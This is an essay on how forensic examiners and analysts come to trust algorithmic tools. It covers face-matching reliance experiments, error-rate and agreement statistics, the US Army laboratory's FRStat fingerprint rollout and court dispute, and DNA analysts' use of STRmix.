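People rely more on an algorithm when the task gets harder. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants judged whether the two faces matched. They then saw a simulated algorithm's answer, which was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their own.

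Average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. The gain was largest when participants had two seconds to look, from about 63 to 78 percent, and smallest when they had ten, from about 68 to 80 percent. They changed their answer on 17.7 percent of pairs with two seconds and 14.8 percent with ten. They did far worse than the algorithm at every viewing time. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant.

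When the algorithm was wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its answer. The proportional drop was 44 percent when they had two seconds and 31 percent when they had ten, but the algorithm made only two errors in each condition, so the difference could be chance. Hurried people may still accept more errors. Participants also could not look at the faces again, which is the first thing a forensic examiner would do after disagreeing with the algorithm.

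Participants' reliance on the algorithm depended more on their confidence in their first answer than on whether the algorithm was right. Those who had been guessing switched to the algorithm's answer on 30 percent of pairs when it was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. Those who had been definite switched on 6.7 percent of pairs in both cases. These rates don't exactly measure how well people could tell the algorithm's right answers from its wrong ones, since a person could switch to a right answer only if their first answer was wrong, and to a wrong answer only if their first was right. But even the definite first answers were correct only 74 percent of the time, less often than the algorithm's.

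So far the algorithms have either been very good or given answers at random. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied the algorithm's quality. In their experiment, 320 people from five European countries each judged 30 pairs of faces, either of ordinary difficulty or hard. Participants answered, saw the algorithm's suggestion and similarity score, and could then revise their answer. For some participants, the algorithm was 95 percent accurate on the first ten pairs, 50 percent on the next ten and 5 percent on the last ten. The table gives participants' average accuracy before and after they saw the suggestions.

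| Accuracy of the algorithm | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |
| Falling, participants notified of each change | 70% → 69% | 58% → 59% |
| Falling, no notice | 71% → 67% | 53% → 52% |

People mostly ignored the terrible algorithm on ordinary pairs, but on hard pairs it lowered their accuracy by 16 points, more than twice what the good algorithm added. Participants with ordinary pairs also found the more accurate algorithms more useful, while those with hard pairs rated good and bad algorithms much more alike. An algorithm that is wrong 95 percent of the time would never pass validation, but a tool that is reliable overall may still do badly on smudged or distorted prints.

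This is awkward for a rule that relies on practitioners' trust. Examiners would most like help with such prints, but if these results carry over, that is also when they are least able to judge its quality.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues draw a further lesson from the falling algorithm. Participants who were not told of the changes moved towards its suggestions on 22 percent of ordinary pairs, compared with 11 percent for those who were told, and they lost more accuracy. Those who were told learned only that a different machine was now making the suggestions, not whether it was better or worse. It is plausible that people who have seen an algorithm do well go on trusting it after it deteriorates. The evidence is thin, though, because each figure comes from 20 people whose scores varied widely, and the losses in accuracy differed by only three points.

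### Trained examiners

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a novice. Where researchers reported session times, the averages ranged from about 10 to 35 minutes, while forensic examiners may spend weeks on a comparison. Few studies have tested trained facial examiners using algorithms, and the experiments that measured trust did not include them. Carragher and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both call for research on professionals with experience of these systems.

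Most of the errors were artificial as well. The real algorithm behind the 2024 experiment got 78 of the 80 pairs right, and the researchers added two mistakes on pairs where its confidence had been lowest. In real use, false matches would often involve people who look very much alike, whom human reviewers would also struggle to tell apart. Trained examiners might catch more planted errors than novices did, but neither group is likely to catch a false match between two people who look almost identical.

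Professional experience does not necessarily make people better at matching faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that officers who compared photographs with live people accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent photographs. Some officers did very well, but their performance was unrelated to their length of experience or training.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested students and passport staff on lists from the software the staff used at work. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight most similar faces. The researchers put an older photograph of the applicant into half the lists and shuffled the order. In the first experiment, students gave the right answer for only 45 percent of adult applicants. In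 the second, 24 staff who reviewed such lists in their daily work did no better than untrained people, despite an average of 8.2 years in the job. Seven specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

The examiners had spent less time at the passport office, 4.3 years on average, although two had long careers elsewhere. They had more training, did more detailed comparisons and had come through a different selection process, so we can't tell from the study which of these made them better. It does show that years of using the software were not enough. The study did not measure trust, and its lists had no scores and no meaningful order, so it provides little evidence about whether examiners would defer to an algorithm.

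The best evidence on examiners and algorithms comes from research in which the examiners did not see the algorithm's answer. NIST describes a 2018 study in which trained examiners did significantly better than untrained groups. The most accurate results came from combining one examiner with one top algorithm, which did better than several examiners together. The researchers collected the two judgments separately and averaged them.

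*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) shows when such averaging helps. The researchers used existing ratings of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners. Participants had rated each pair from 1 (sure it was the same person) to 5 (sure it was two different people). The researchers rescaled the algorithm's scores to match, then averaged them with each person's ratings. If the algorithm leans slightly towards "different" at 3.4 and the examiner is sure of a match at 1, the average is 2.2, which favours a match. If the algorithm is at 4.8 and the examiner is unsure at 3, the average is 3.9, which favours "different", in line with the algorithm.

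Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a more match-like rating than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the paper's example, the algorithm scored 0.947. Averaging a person's ratings with the algorithm's generally improved on the algorithm alone if the person scored at least 0.855, which is 0.092 below the algorithm. For people who scored lower, the average usually did worse than the algorithm alone. Using the average for people who met that threshold and the algorithm alone for the rest gave a mean score of 0.969.

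This method does not depend on trust, because the examiner never sees the algorithm's output and so cannot defer to it or overrule it. A fixed rule decides how much each judgment counts. Swofford and Champod's Level 2 is similar in that the examiner decides first and then uses the algorithm according to written procedures. But FRStat relies on the minutiae the examiner has marked, so one bad mark can distort both judgments, whereas the face algorithm and the examiner each start from the photographs. An averaged rating could be difficult to defend in court because it is not any one person's opinion.

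The figure of 0.092 is specific to these faces and this algorithm. Phillips and colleagues chose it because it gave the best results on the same data. On a second test, people even further behind the algorithm could still help. To use the method, a laboratory would need to know how accurate each examiner is, and the 2024 experiment suggests that it can't learn this by asking examiners how confident they are.

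## Can casework teach an examiner how reliable a tool is?

Swofford and Champod expect examiners to come to trust an algorithm by using it on real cases. That trust is warranted only if examiners can learn from those cases how often the algorithm is right. Usually they can't, because nobody in the laboratory knows who left the print. Trust can grow without this information. In the face-matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues, participants became more trusting within one session, although nobody told them the right answers.

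### What examiners find out

Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) point out in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* that nobody can know for certain where a trace in casework came from. An examiner may later hear that the suspect confessed, or that DNA from the scene pointed to the same person. But examiners get such news only in some cases, and it isn't always independent of the fingerprint report, since a suspect may plead guilty because of the report. A missed match is even less likely to come to light, because the case may go unsolved. The FBI withdrew its mistaken identification in the Madrid case after the Spanish police matched the print to another man, but a second police force rarely examines the same print.

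Robson and colleagues gave 44 fingerprint examiners 24 pairs of prints of known origin, half of them from the same finger, and chose pairs that were very hard to tell apart. The examiners leaned towards "same" on 64 of 541 pairs from different fingers (12 percent) and towards "different" on 119 of 515 pairs from the same finger (23 percent). These rates are a poor guide to casework, because the examiners worked under time limits, without their usual tools, and couldn't call a pair inconclusive. But as in casework, they got no feedback, so they didn't learn which pairs they had got wrong.

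After years of practice, examiners still disagree about how often even their own methods fail. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which Murrie and colleagues asked 183 practitioners from several forensic disciplines about error rates. For pattern evidence, some thought a false positive was impossible and others put the rate at one in two. 79 percent of respondents couldn't cite a source for their estimates, and only 12 people could name a particular article or study.

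Feedback may be what makes experience useful. According to *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, better access to feedback and deliberate practice may explain why specialist facial examiners tend to outperform staff such as passport officers, whose accuracy does not improve with years in the job.

### Counting errors

A laboratory can estimate an algorithm's error rate from known-answer tests, though even a flawless run of them proves less than one might expect. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* independent trials right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

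(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 50 trials without an error, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on an algorithm's error rate is about 6 percent. It falls to 1 percent after 300 trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000. An algorithm that errs on one print in 50 still has a 36 percent chance of getting 50 in a row right. If the algorithm makes a single error, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, or 1.6 percent after 300 trials.

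A laboratory has to do the calculation separately for each kind of evidence. Suppose it runs 300 trials without an error, but only 30 of the prints are smudged. The bound on the error rate for smudged prints is then about 10 percent, regardless of the results on the other 270. False matches and missed matches also need separate counts, because only pairs from different fingers can produce a false match. If half of the 300 pairs came from different fingers, the bound on false matches is 2 percent. The trials also have to be independent, so 50 comparisons that all involve the same latent print count as far fewer than 50 independent trials.

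A case can help estimate a tool's error rate only if someone learns whether the tool's answer was correct. An examiner could use an algorithm on 3,000 prints over ten years, never notice an error, and still be unable to put any upper bound on its error rate.

### What agreement can show

Examiners can see whether an algorithm agrees with them, but more frequent agreement does not necessarily mean that the algorithm is more accurate. Suppose an examiner and an algorithm each make the wrong choice between "same finger" and "different fingers" 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 90.25 percent of comparisons (0.95 × 0.95) and both are wrong on 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05), so they agree 90.5 percent of the time. If they always err on the same comparisons, they agree 100 percent of the time, but each is still wrong on 5 percent. The table gives the results for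 1,000 comparisons.

| How the two sets of errors fall | Agreements | Disagreements | Agreements on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same comparison | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Independently | 905 | 95 | 2.5 |
| Always on the same comparison | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

The laboratory with perfect agreement is the worst off, because it has 50 wrong answers and no disagreement to make anyone look again. In practice, the examiner and the software will probably make some of the same errors, because a smudge or a close resemblance between two people's prints can mislead both. FRStat is especially prone to shared errors because it depends on the features the examiner marks.

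Judging a tool by how often it agrees with the examiner can also make a good tool look bad. If an examiner errs on 10 percent of comparisons and an algorithm errs on 1 percent, again independently, they will disagree on 108 comparisons in 1,000, and the examiner will be wrong in 99 of them. But an examiner who trusts their own opinion will blame the software for all 108 and conclude that it fails about 11 percent of the time. Seeing more cases would only make the examiner more confident in this mistaken estimate.

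Disagreements still give some information about error rates. When there are only two possible answers, either the examiner or the algorithm must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 95 of 1,000 comparisons, for instance, their error rates total at least 9.5 percent. This reasoning doesn't cover every disagreement in practice, because examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive. If an examiner does so and the algorithm reports a high likelihood ratio, neither has necessarily made a mistake.

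### What a laboratory can learn at each level

Swofford and Champod see Level 1 partly as a chance to evaluate an algorithm in operation, but optional use is poorly suited to that. Examiners who run a tool only when they are in doubt will mostly see it on difficult prints, where it probably performs worst, while those who use it to quickly confirm easy cases will mostly see it at its best. Even if both groups learned the correct answer in every case, neither could fairly judge how the tool performs across the laboratory's whole caseload. The record will also lack any awkward outputs that examiners dismissed without writing them down.

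Level 2 removes the self-selection because every comparison produces both an output and an opinion that the examiner formed before seeing it. The laboratory can count disagreements by type of print and notice if they suddenly become more common after a software update. The Army laboratory's record was less complete because it covered only associations. The output can't have influenced the examiner's opinion, although the two may still share errors. Re-examining a disagreement usually gives the laboratory a third opinion instead of the true answer.

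At Level 3 the examiner sees the algorithm's output first, and agreement loses most of its value as evidence. In the earlier example, the examiner and the algorithm each err independently 5 percent of the time, so they disagree on 95 comparisons in 1,000. If the examiner sees the output first and adopts the algorithm's answer in half of those cases, regardless of who is right, agreement rises from 90.5 to about 95 percent. The examiner's error rate stays at 5 percent, because deferring corrects as many mistakes as it introduces. But the number of comparisons on which both give the same wrong answer rises from 2.5 to about 26 in 1,000. A manager who looked only at agreement would think the new arrangement was working better.

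This is awkward for the experience-based rule, because a laboratory needs established trust to enter Level 3 but then loses its best casework record for checking that trust. At Level 4, examiners give no opinion about the source, so the laboratory has nothing to compare with the tool's output.

### How trust changes with use

Psychologists call the trust that people acquire through experience with a system *learned trust*. They distinguish it from a person's general tendency to trust machines and from the effects of the situation, such as workload and risk. Using a system clearly changes how much people trust it, but often by amounts that have little to do with its reliability.

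In the experiment behind *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants viewed a series of images and then did 40 trials in which they picked out the one they had seen. On each trial they answered alone, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. This is the order of work at Level 2. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure reduced trust more if the final outcome was bad, and a success raised it more if the participant's own first answer had been wrong. Yet a failure is equally good evidence about an aid's reliability whether or not the person catches it in time. Examiners would find it even harder to adjust their trust correctly, because they seldom learn which outputs were failures.

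The timing of errors also affects trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to play military operators or social media moderators. Each saw a simulated classifier's verdicts on 14 images. For most participants, the classifier raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point; for the rest, it made no mistakes. Trust depended on when the error came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could inflate trust by ordering the outputs so that the best come last.

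It isn't clear whether early errors damage trust more than late ones. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which trust in a robot fell furthest when the robot failed at the end of a task, and another in which severe errors reduced trust more at the beginning. A laboratory therefore can't predict whether a bad first week will put examiners off a tool for good. But two examiners who see the same number of errors in a different order may end up trusting the tool to different degrees.

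People can also fail to notice when a tool improves. In one experiment, automation that was right only half the time at first became more reliable, but users' trust in it fell. One of the researchers explains in *Most people don't trust automation* that users got no direct feedback on performance, so anyone who wasn't assessing the automation themselves would not have known it was improving. When reliability rose from 70 to 100 percent, trust did increase. An examiner who learned to distrust an early version of a comparison model might likewise keep distrusting a much better one.

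Long periods of reliable operation bring the opposite danger, complacency, which means monitoring automation less closely than one should. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts are prone to it as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. That is a serious problem for a rule that treats experience as the main qualification for more automation.

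Fingerprint laboratories often have a backlog, and that kind of pressure encourages complacency. If a tool errs once in 1,000 comparisons and an examiner does 300 a year, the examiner will see a wrong output about once every three years. In the meantime, careful checking will seem like wasted effort, and the examiner will get almost no practice at catching mistakes.

Routine use may also weaken the skills examiners need to judge a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after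 (22.4 percent). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*.

The drop of six percentage points is worrying but uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the researchers did not assign doctors or periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on live video also differs from comparing two still images at leisure. If fingerprint examiners did lose skill in the same way, the risk would be lowest at Level 2, where they still compare every pair unaided, and highest at Level 4. A laboratory that found a fault in its software after several years at Level 4 might want to move back down, but its examiners could be out of practice.

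### Twelve weeks with an AI assistant

Few studies follow people in forensic science as they get used to a new tool. *Generative artificial intelligence in forensic science education* (Tarttelin Hernández, Haines and colleagues, 2026) studied undergraduates at the University of Technology Sydney during a 12-week subject on crime scenes. The students worked in small teams on simulated scenes in eight three-hour sessions. From the second week, their teachers asked them to try Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, as a source of advice. Each student submitted five reflections on the experience for assessment, and 20 of the 101 students later agreed to let the researchers analyse theirs.

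Many students were curious but sceptical at first, and found the assistant "one more thing" to manage during a practical session. By the end, most reported that using it had become second nature. They said they used it for jobs such as listing hazards and planning a search, but made the decisions with serious consequences themselves.

This looks like the progress from experience to trust that Swofford and Champod have in mind, and Tarttelin Hernández and colleagues describe it as calibration. But their evidence is what students wrote about their own attitudes, in work they knew teachers would grade. The study didn't measure how often Copilot was right, or whether students got better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. A complacent user might also say that a tool had become second nature. And the 20 volunteers may have differed from the other 81 students.

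Students changed their minds partly through using the assistant, but some also became more willing to experiment after a workshop that explained what it was for. They could check much of Copilot's advice against published sources, whereas examiners doing casework have no reference book that can confirm the likelihood ratio for a particular pair of prints.

Even with that advantage, some students drew the wrong lesson. They complained that Copilot's answers were generic or contained invented details, and became more sceptical of it. But the teachers found that many of the students' questions lacked the context Copilot needed. The students were partly blaming the tool for how they had used it, and without the teachers they might never have found out. An examiner who marks minutiae badly and then dismisses the resulting ratio could make the same mistake.

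Lessons about a tool can also go out of date. Copilot improved so much during the subject that by the end it could do tasks it had failed at the start. A few students refused to use it in the practical sessions, so they didn't see the improvement for themselves. At Level 1, an examiner who gives up on a tool after a poor first impression can keep that impression indefinitely.

### What experience does teach

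Casework can still help prepare an examiner for more automation. Examiners need to know more about a tool than its error rate, and they can learn some of this without knowing who left the print. For example, an examiner might move one doubtful minutia slightly, run the software again and see the ratio fall from 13 to 4. The examiner would then know that the result for this print is fragile. Repeated use can also show which images the software can't process and which kinds of marks tend to cause trouble.

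The students' reflections modestly support this view. Several reported that they had learned to ask more specific questions and got more relevant answers as a result, and one said the assistant handled hazard management and contamination protocols well. These are self-reports, but the teachers also judged that most students had progressed from little or no understanding of AI to an intermediate level. Knowing a tool's limits also seems to matter for trust. Kraus and colleagues measured people's trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives, and they regard information about what a system can and can't do as crucial to calibrating trust early on. A laboratory can supply much of that information in training instead of waiting for examiners to discover it case by case.

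Swofford and Champod's strongest argument for gradual experience is that an examiner may have to explain in court how the algorithm works in outline, how well it performed in validation, when the examiner ran it and how far it affected the conclusion. They cite a 2019 article in which the legal scholar Nutter argues that an expert would probably have to testify in person about machine-learning evidence, because American defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. Nutter also expects jurors' trust in the machine to depend partly on how credible they find the expert.

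An examiner who has used a tool on hundreds of prints can describe from memory how it fits into an examination and what they do when it disagrees with them, but they need the validation results to say how often it is wrong. Answering "I've used it for years and never had a problem" would give the court a very poor reason to trust the tool. It is plausible that experience with a tool helps examiners testify about it, but this is largely untested. Swofford and Champod rely on legal commentary and on research about people's acceptance of algorithms, neither of which shows that examiners testify more accurately after months of use.

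*Current state*, a 2026 review of how experts interpret DNA that may have been transferred between people or objects, describes new guidance from Britain's Forensic Science Regulator. Under the guidance, experts may draw on personal experience where there are no relevant and robust experimental data, but they should calibrate it regularly through collaboration and activities such as proficiency tests. The review also cites research on handwriting experts, from which Martire and colleagues concluded that forensic scientists should be cautious about likelihood ratios based on experience. The guidance applies to experts' judgments of evidence, but an examiner's opinion of an algorithm is also a judgment from experience and needs the same checks.

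## What happened in laboratories that adopted algorithms?

The US Army's criminal investigation laboratory introduced FRStat with training and a pilot before the output affected any report, much as Swofford and Champod would later recommend. DNA laboratories, by contrast, adopted probabilistic genotyping software because they were receiving mixtures of several people's DNA that analysts could not interpret without it. Most of what we know about both cases comes from insiders, and neither account includes a count of casework errors.

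### From minutiae to a ratio

In *FRStat*, Koertner (2025) explains the tool's calculation to fellow examiners. The examiner marks between 5 and 15 minutiae on the latent print and the corresponding points on the exemplar. For each pair of points, FRStat measures how far apart they are and how much their angles differ, then combines the results into one similarity score. It compares that score with two stored sets of scores for the same number of minutiae, one from pairs of prints from the same finger and one from pairs from different fingers. Most sets contain about 2,000 scores.

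FRStat ratio = share of same-finger scores below this score / share of different-finger scores above it

Suppose a score is higher than 89 percent of same-finger scores, and only 0.71 percent of different-finger scores are higher than it. The ratio is 0.89 / 0.0071, or about 125. In practice, FRStat takes the two shares from smooth curves fitted to the stored scores, because very high scores from different fingers are too rare to count reliably. It also allows for variation in where examiners place their marks, and reports the low end of the resulting range.

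### Two years of preparation

Swofford traces the rollout to February 2015, when managers told examiners to stop reporting that a print came from a particular person and to describe the probability of the findings instead. Most examiners didn't see the need and worried that the change would confuse investigators and jurors. The managers postponed it for nine months and ran workshops, weekly at first, on logic, probability and statistics. When the new wording came into use that November, investigators and lawyers asked very few questions. The resistance came from examiners at other laboratories, who behaved as if the Army had broken "a sacred code".

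The Army's examiners had more than a year's practice with probabilistic conclusions before anyone ran FRStat on a live case. They also had results from evaluations on prints of known origin and trial runs on casework data, which came before FRStat was introduced in stages (Swofford, Koertner and Salyards, 2017, *Toward Reform*).

The laboratory first taught examiners the calculations behind FRStat, then decided this was excessive and focused on how to use the tool, how it had performed and where it failed. Examiners had to pass an oral and practical test on FRStat, but nobody formally tested what they had learned about statistics. This standard seems sensible for people who operate the software, but meeting it would not enable them to find a fault in the fitted curves.

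During the pilot, managers recorded conflicts between FRStat and the examiners and investigated the causes. Usually the examiner had marked the minutiae imprecisely, or had marked only as many as they needed to feel sure. Such conflicts became much rarer as examiners got used to the tool. This is the clearest sign in the rollout that examiners learned something useful from experience, although they learned how to operate the tool, not how often it was wrong. Swofford gives no counts. The examiners may have stopped understating the evidence for true matches, or they may simply have learned what it took to reach the threshold.

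Managers allowed the use of FRStat only after examiners had reached their opinions, partly because they feared that examiners who saw the ratio first would rely on it too heavily. They also wanted a human opinion to fall back on if a court rejected the software.

Examiners had other worries. Koertner quotes one who complained that "the managers value the FRStat score over my opinion", and another who was baffled that 15 matching points could produce a ratio of only 10. Over time most examiners became advocates for the tool, whom Koertner jokingly calls "disciples". The slides attribute this change to statistics courses, practice at testifying, management support, and opportunities to travel, teach and advance their careers. Several of these would have won examiners over just as well if the tool had been bad.

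### A disputed number in court

The first trial with an FRStat result was a court-martial on drug charges in 2018, and neither side challenged the number. The first civilian case was far more contentious. In 2011 a Texas jury had convicted Areli Escobar of murder after an examiner testified that Escobar's print was on a lotion bottle near the victim's body. The examiner had excluded Escobar but changed that opinion as the trial began. Escobar's lawyers later argued that flat claims of a match were unscientific and cited the Army laboratory's move to probabilistic wording.

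Prosecutors responded by hiring Swofford, who associated the print with Escobar, had another examiner verify the result blind, and obtained an FRStat ratio of about 150,000. The defence retained the statistician Cedric Neumann to challenge it. Prosecutors initially declined to claim that FRStat would meet the legal test for scientific evidence, arguing that the defence had raised probabilistic methods first. The judge heard both experts in June 2019 and found in December 2020 that new science had not significantly undermined the fingerprint evidence. The ruling did not address FRStat.

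In *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, Neumann (2019) first objects to the wording of the Army's reports, which stated that the observed correspondence was a given number of times more probable if the prints shared a source than if they didn't. That wording describes a likelihood ratio, which FRStat doesn't calculate. A likelihood ratio compares how often the observed score occurs among prints from the same source with how often it occurs among prints from different sources. FRStat compares how often lower scores occur in one group with how often higher scores occur in the other.

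FRStat's ratio can differ greatly from the likelihood ratio. In a hypothetical example, scores very close to the observed one occur in 1 percent of same-finger pairs and 1 percent of different-finger pairs. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the score is worthless as evidence. But if 10 percent of same-finger scores are lower than the observed score and 2 percent of different-finger scores are higher, FRStat's ratio is 10 divided by 2, or 5. In Neumann's simulations, ratios calculated this way generally overstated the strength of the evidence.

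A score that measures only similarity also doesn't account for how rare the shared features are, which Neumann illustrates with blood types. Two random Americans share an ABO type about 38 percent of the time, so a bare report that the types match would give a ratio of 1 / 0.38, or 2.6. If both samples are AB, which 4 percent of people have, the proper ratio is 25. If both are O, it is less than 2.3. FRStat likewise uses the same stored scores for every print with a given number of minutiae, however common or unusual their arrangement.

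Neumann next criticizes the fitted curves, which matter most to an innocent suspect whose print happens to look very similar. For 15 minutiae, the curve predicts that 73 in 100,000 pairs from different fingers will score above zero on FRStat's raw scale. In the developers' data, 35 of about 2,700 did, roughly 18 times the predicted rate. This comparison exaggerates the fault, because 30 of the 35 came from 200 pairs that the developers had chosen for their close resemblance. Among the other 2,500 pairs, five scored above zero, a little under three times the predicted rate. Neumann admits that pooling the pairs is questionable. But examiners run FRStat only when they already think two prints match, so any pairs from different fingers that they enter are likely to be look-alikes.

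The developers had tested look-alikes directly by searching latent prints against a database of more than 100 million prints and pairing each latent print with the most similar print from another finger. The table shows how often these wrong pairs received high ratios when the minutiae came from around a delta, a point where ridges from three directions meet. Each row covers 97 to 100 pairs.

| Minutiae marked | Ratio above 10 | Ratio above 1,000 | Ratio above 100,000 |
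|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| 12 | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| 15 | 8% | 6% | 1% |

The Army laboratory's threshold is 10, so about a fifth of the look-alikes with eight minutiae would have passed. Koertner reports that FRStat often rejected more than 99 percent of wrong pairs in validation. Both figures come from the developers' own tests, and they differ depending on whether the developers paired the prints at random or chose them for their resemblance.

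Neumann concludes that FRStat performs worse than examiners and that using it in casework would quickly lead to miscarriages of justice. The comparison may make examiners look better than they are, since the Chinese agencies tested on two worst-case look-alikes also made many false identifications. Neumann also overlooks that the Army laboratory used FRStat only to block associations, never to create them. Even a filter that let a fifth of look-alikes through would stop some mistakes, though probably fewer than the table suggests, because the pairs that two examiners wrongly match are likely to be the most similar.

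The number in the report is a bigger problem because, if a false association passes the threshold, the court receives a ratio that makes the mistake look scientifically measured.

Swofford had helped build the tool and Neumann had worked for the defence, so neither expert was independent. Swofford replies that poor wording doesn't make the method invalid, and that the developers never presented the ratio as a likelihood ratio. Two outside reviewers, Simone Gittelson and Karen Kafadar, gave affidavits that prosecutors used to support the method. But Swofford accepts that the reports were ambiguous, and recommends stating in them that FRStat is a quality check and does not measure the weight of the evidence.

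The laboratory also consulted independent statisticians, and Koertner shows the revised wording. It gives the two shares separately, such as the 89 percent and 0.71 percent in the earlier example, instead of dividing one by the other. This is an improvement because readers can see the estimated rate of equally strong or stronger false matches. But the new wording doesn't correct the curves, so the 0.71 percent may still be too low.

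### Other laboratories stayed away

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2019) described FRStat as the only method of its kind known to be in operational use in the United States. By April 2025 the Army laboratory was apparently still using it, and its examiners had testified about it eight times. No other laboratory had used it in casework.

Laboratories had ample opportunity to try the software. The developers sent it to more than 80 forensic organisations, and people downloaded the later open-source version over 1,000 times. Koertner alone gave more than 40 presentations. Forensic Technology Center of Excellence's *IPTES 2018* (2018) describes a workshop that covered the basic statistics, practical examples, the tool's limitations, and suggested policies for laboratories.

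According to Koertner, examiners elsewhere thought that the tool took too long, gave slightly different results each time and still depended on human marking. They were afraid to testify about statistics, and they noticed that nobody else was using the tool. They also worried that its scores might understate the strength of the evidence, which is nearly the opposite of Neumann's complaint. Another obstacle was the lack of technical support, which is a good reason for a small laboratory to decline free software.

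The Army laboratory has since adopted another tool, open-source software that scores the quality of fingerprints. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST releases latent fingerprint biometrics training data quality assessment software* quoted Koertner as saying, without giving figures, that the software and a NIST collection of fingerprints had helped the laboratory assess prints more objectively. A quality score also requires less trust than FRStat's ratio, because it doesn't show a court whether two prints match.

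### When analysts cannot do without the software

A swab from a gun may hold traces of DNA from three or four people. The laboratory copies the DNA and produces a graph whose peaks show the alleles (the variants a person carries) at 15 locations. Each person has two alleles at each location, which may be identical. If two people contributed to a sample and one location shows alleles 12, 14 and 16, six pairs of profiles could explain the result. One person might have 12 and 14 and the other 14 and 16, or one might have two copies of 12 and the other 14 and 16. Real samples are harder to interpret because some alleles fail to appear, stray ones get in, and copying creates small false peaks. The software weighs the possible combinations and calculates a likelihood ratio for whether a particular person contributed.

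Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2023), in *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?*, interviewed ten DNA analysts at a large American laboratory that mainly used the program STRmix. They also interviewed a defence lawyer and read ten court opinions from 2015 to 2022. The laboratory did not allow recording, so the researchers typed notes as people spoke. The study is good evidence of how analysts describe their work, but it did not measure their accuracy.

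The analysts insisted they were in charge. They compared STRmix to a calculator, and one said, "It's 'the analyst says', not 'STRmix says'". Yet some also said they could not complete most cases without it. They could in principle do the calculations by hand, but one estimated this would take thousands of hours.

Analysts first check whether a result makes sense given the graph and their experience, then look at the program's diagnostic statistics. If something seems wrong, they may run the program again, copy more DNA or reconsider how many people contributed. One analyst could see that a sample came mostly from one person, but STRmix had started from equal shares and failed to find the major contributor. The laboratory's rules did not allow the analyst to separate the mixture by hand. After consulting a supervisor and the manual, the analyst changed the starting shares from 50–50 to 90–10,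 and the program then produced the expected answer.

The correction may well have been right, and recognising that sort of failure takes skill. But an analyst who investigates only surprising results will miss errors that look plausible, and one who adjusts the settings until the program's result matches their own can't count the match as independent support. The study does not show how often such adjustments improved or worsened a result.

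Because the analysts needed the program's number, they seldom simply overrode it. According to one senior analyst, FBI guidelines began to require statistics for a comparison around 2012, and without them the laboratory would have had to call a mixture inconclusive. Analysts also used STRmix to settle disagreements. One explained that colleagues were less likely to take offence if the correction seemed to come from the software. This reduces conflict, but an analyst with a sound objection may give way too easily.

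Experience did not reliably protect analysts from hidden faults. An audit of the source code of FST, an earlier program developed by New York City's medical examiner, revealed that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without the analysts' knowledge. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues report that this overstated the likelihood of guilt. The discovery helped end the use of FST around 2017. An analyst who checks whether a result looks right is unlikely to notice a likelihood ratio that is merely too high, especially for a mixture nobody can work out by hand.

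### "Is your accuser me, or is it the software?"

In court, analysts present themselves as impartial scientists who explain the data and leave the question of guilt to the jury. The software makes that role harder to maintain. Lawyers had asked one analyst how someone who was neither a statistician nor the program's developer could be an expert on its statistics. The analyst also worried about defendants' constitutional right to confront their accusers, and asked, "Is your accuser me, or is it the software?" In response, the analyst stressed that a human makes every final decision.

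That answer is only partly convincing. The analyst chooses important inputs, including the number of contributors, and can reject a result that makes no sense. But the developers made many of the choices that shape the likelihood ratio, and the analyst may not know about them. The defence lawyer described a witness who was so afraid of misstating the ratio that she read the same passage of her report about 20 times. Long practice with the program might not have enabled her to explain it.

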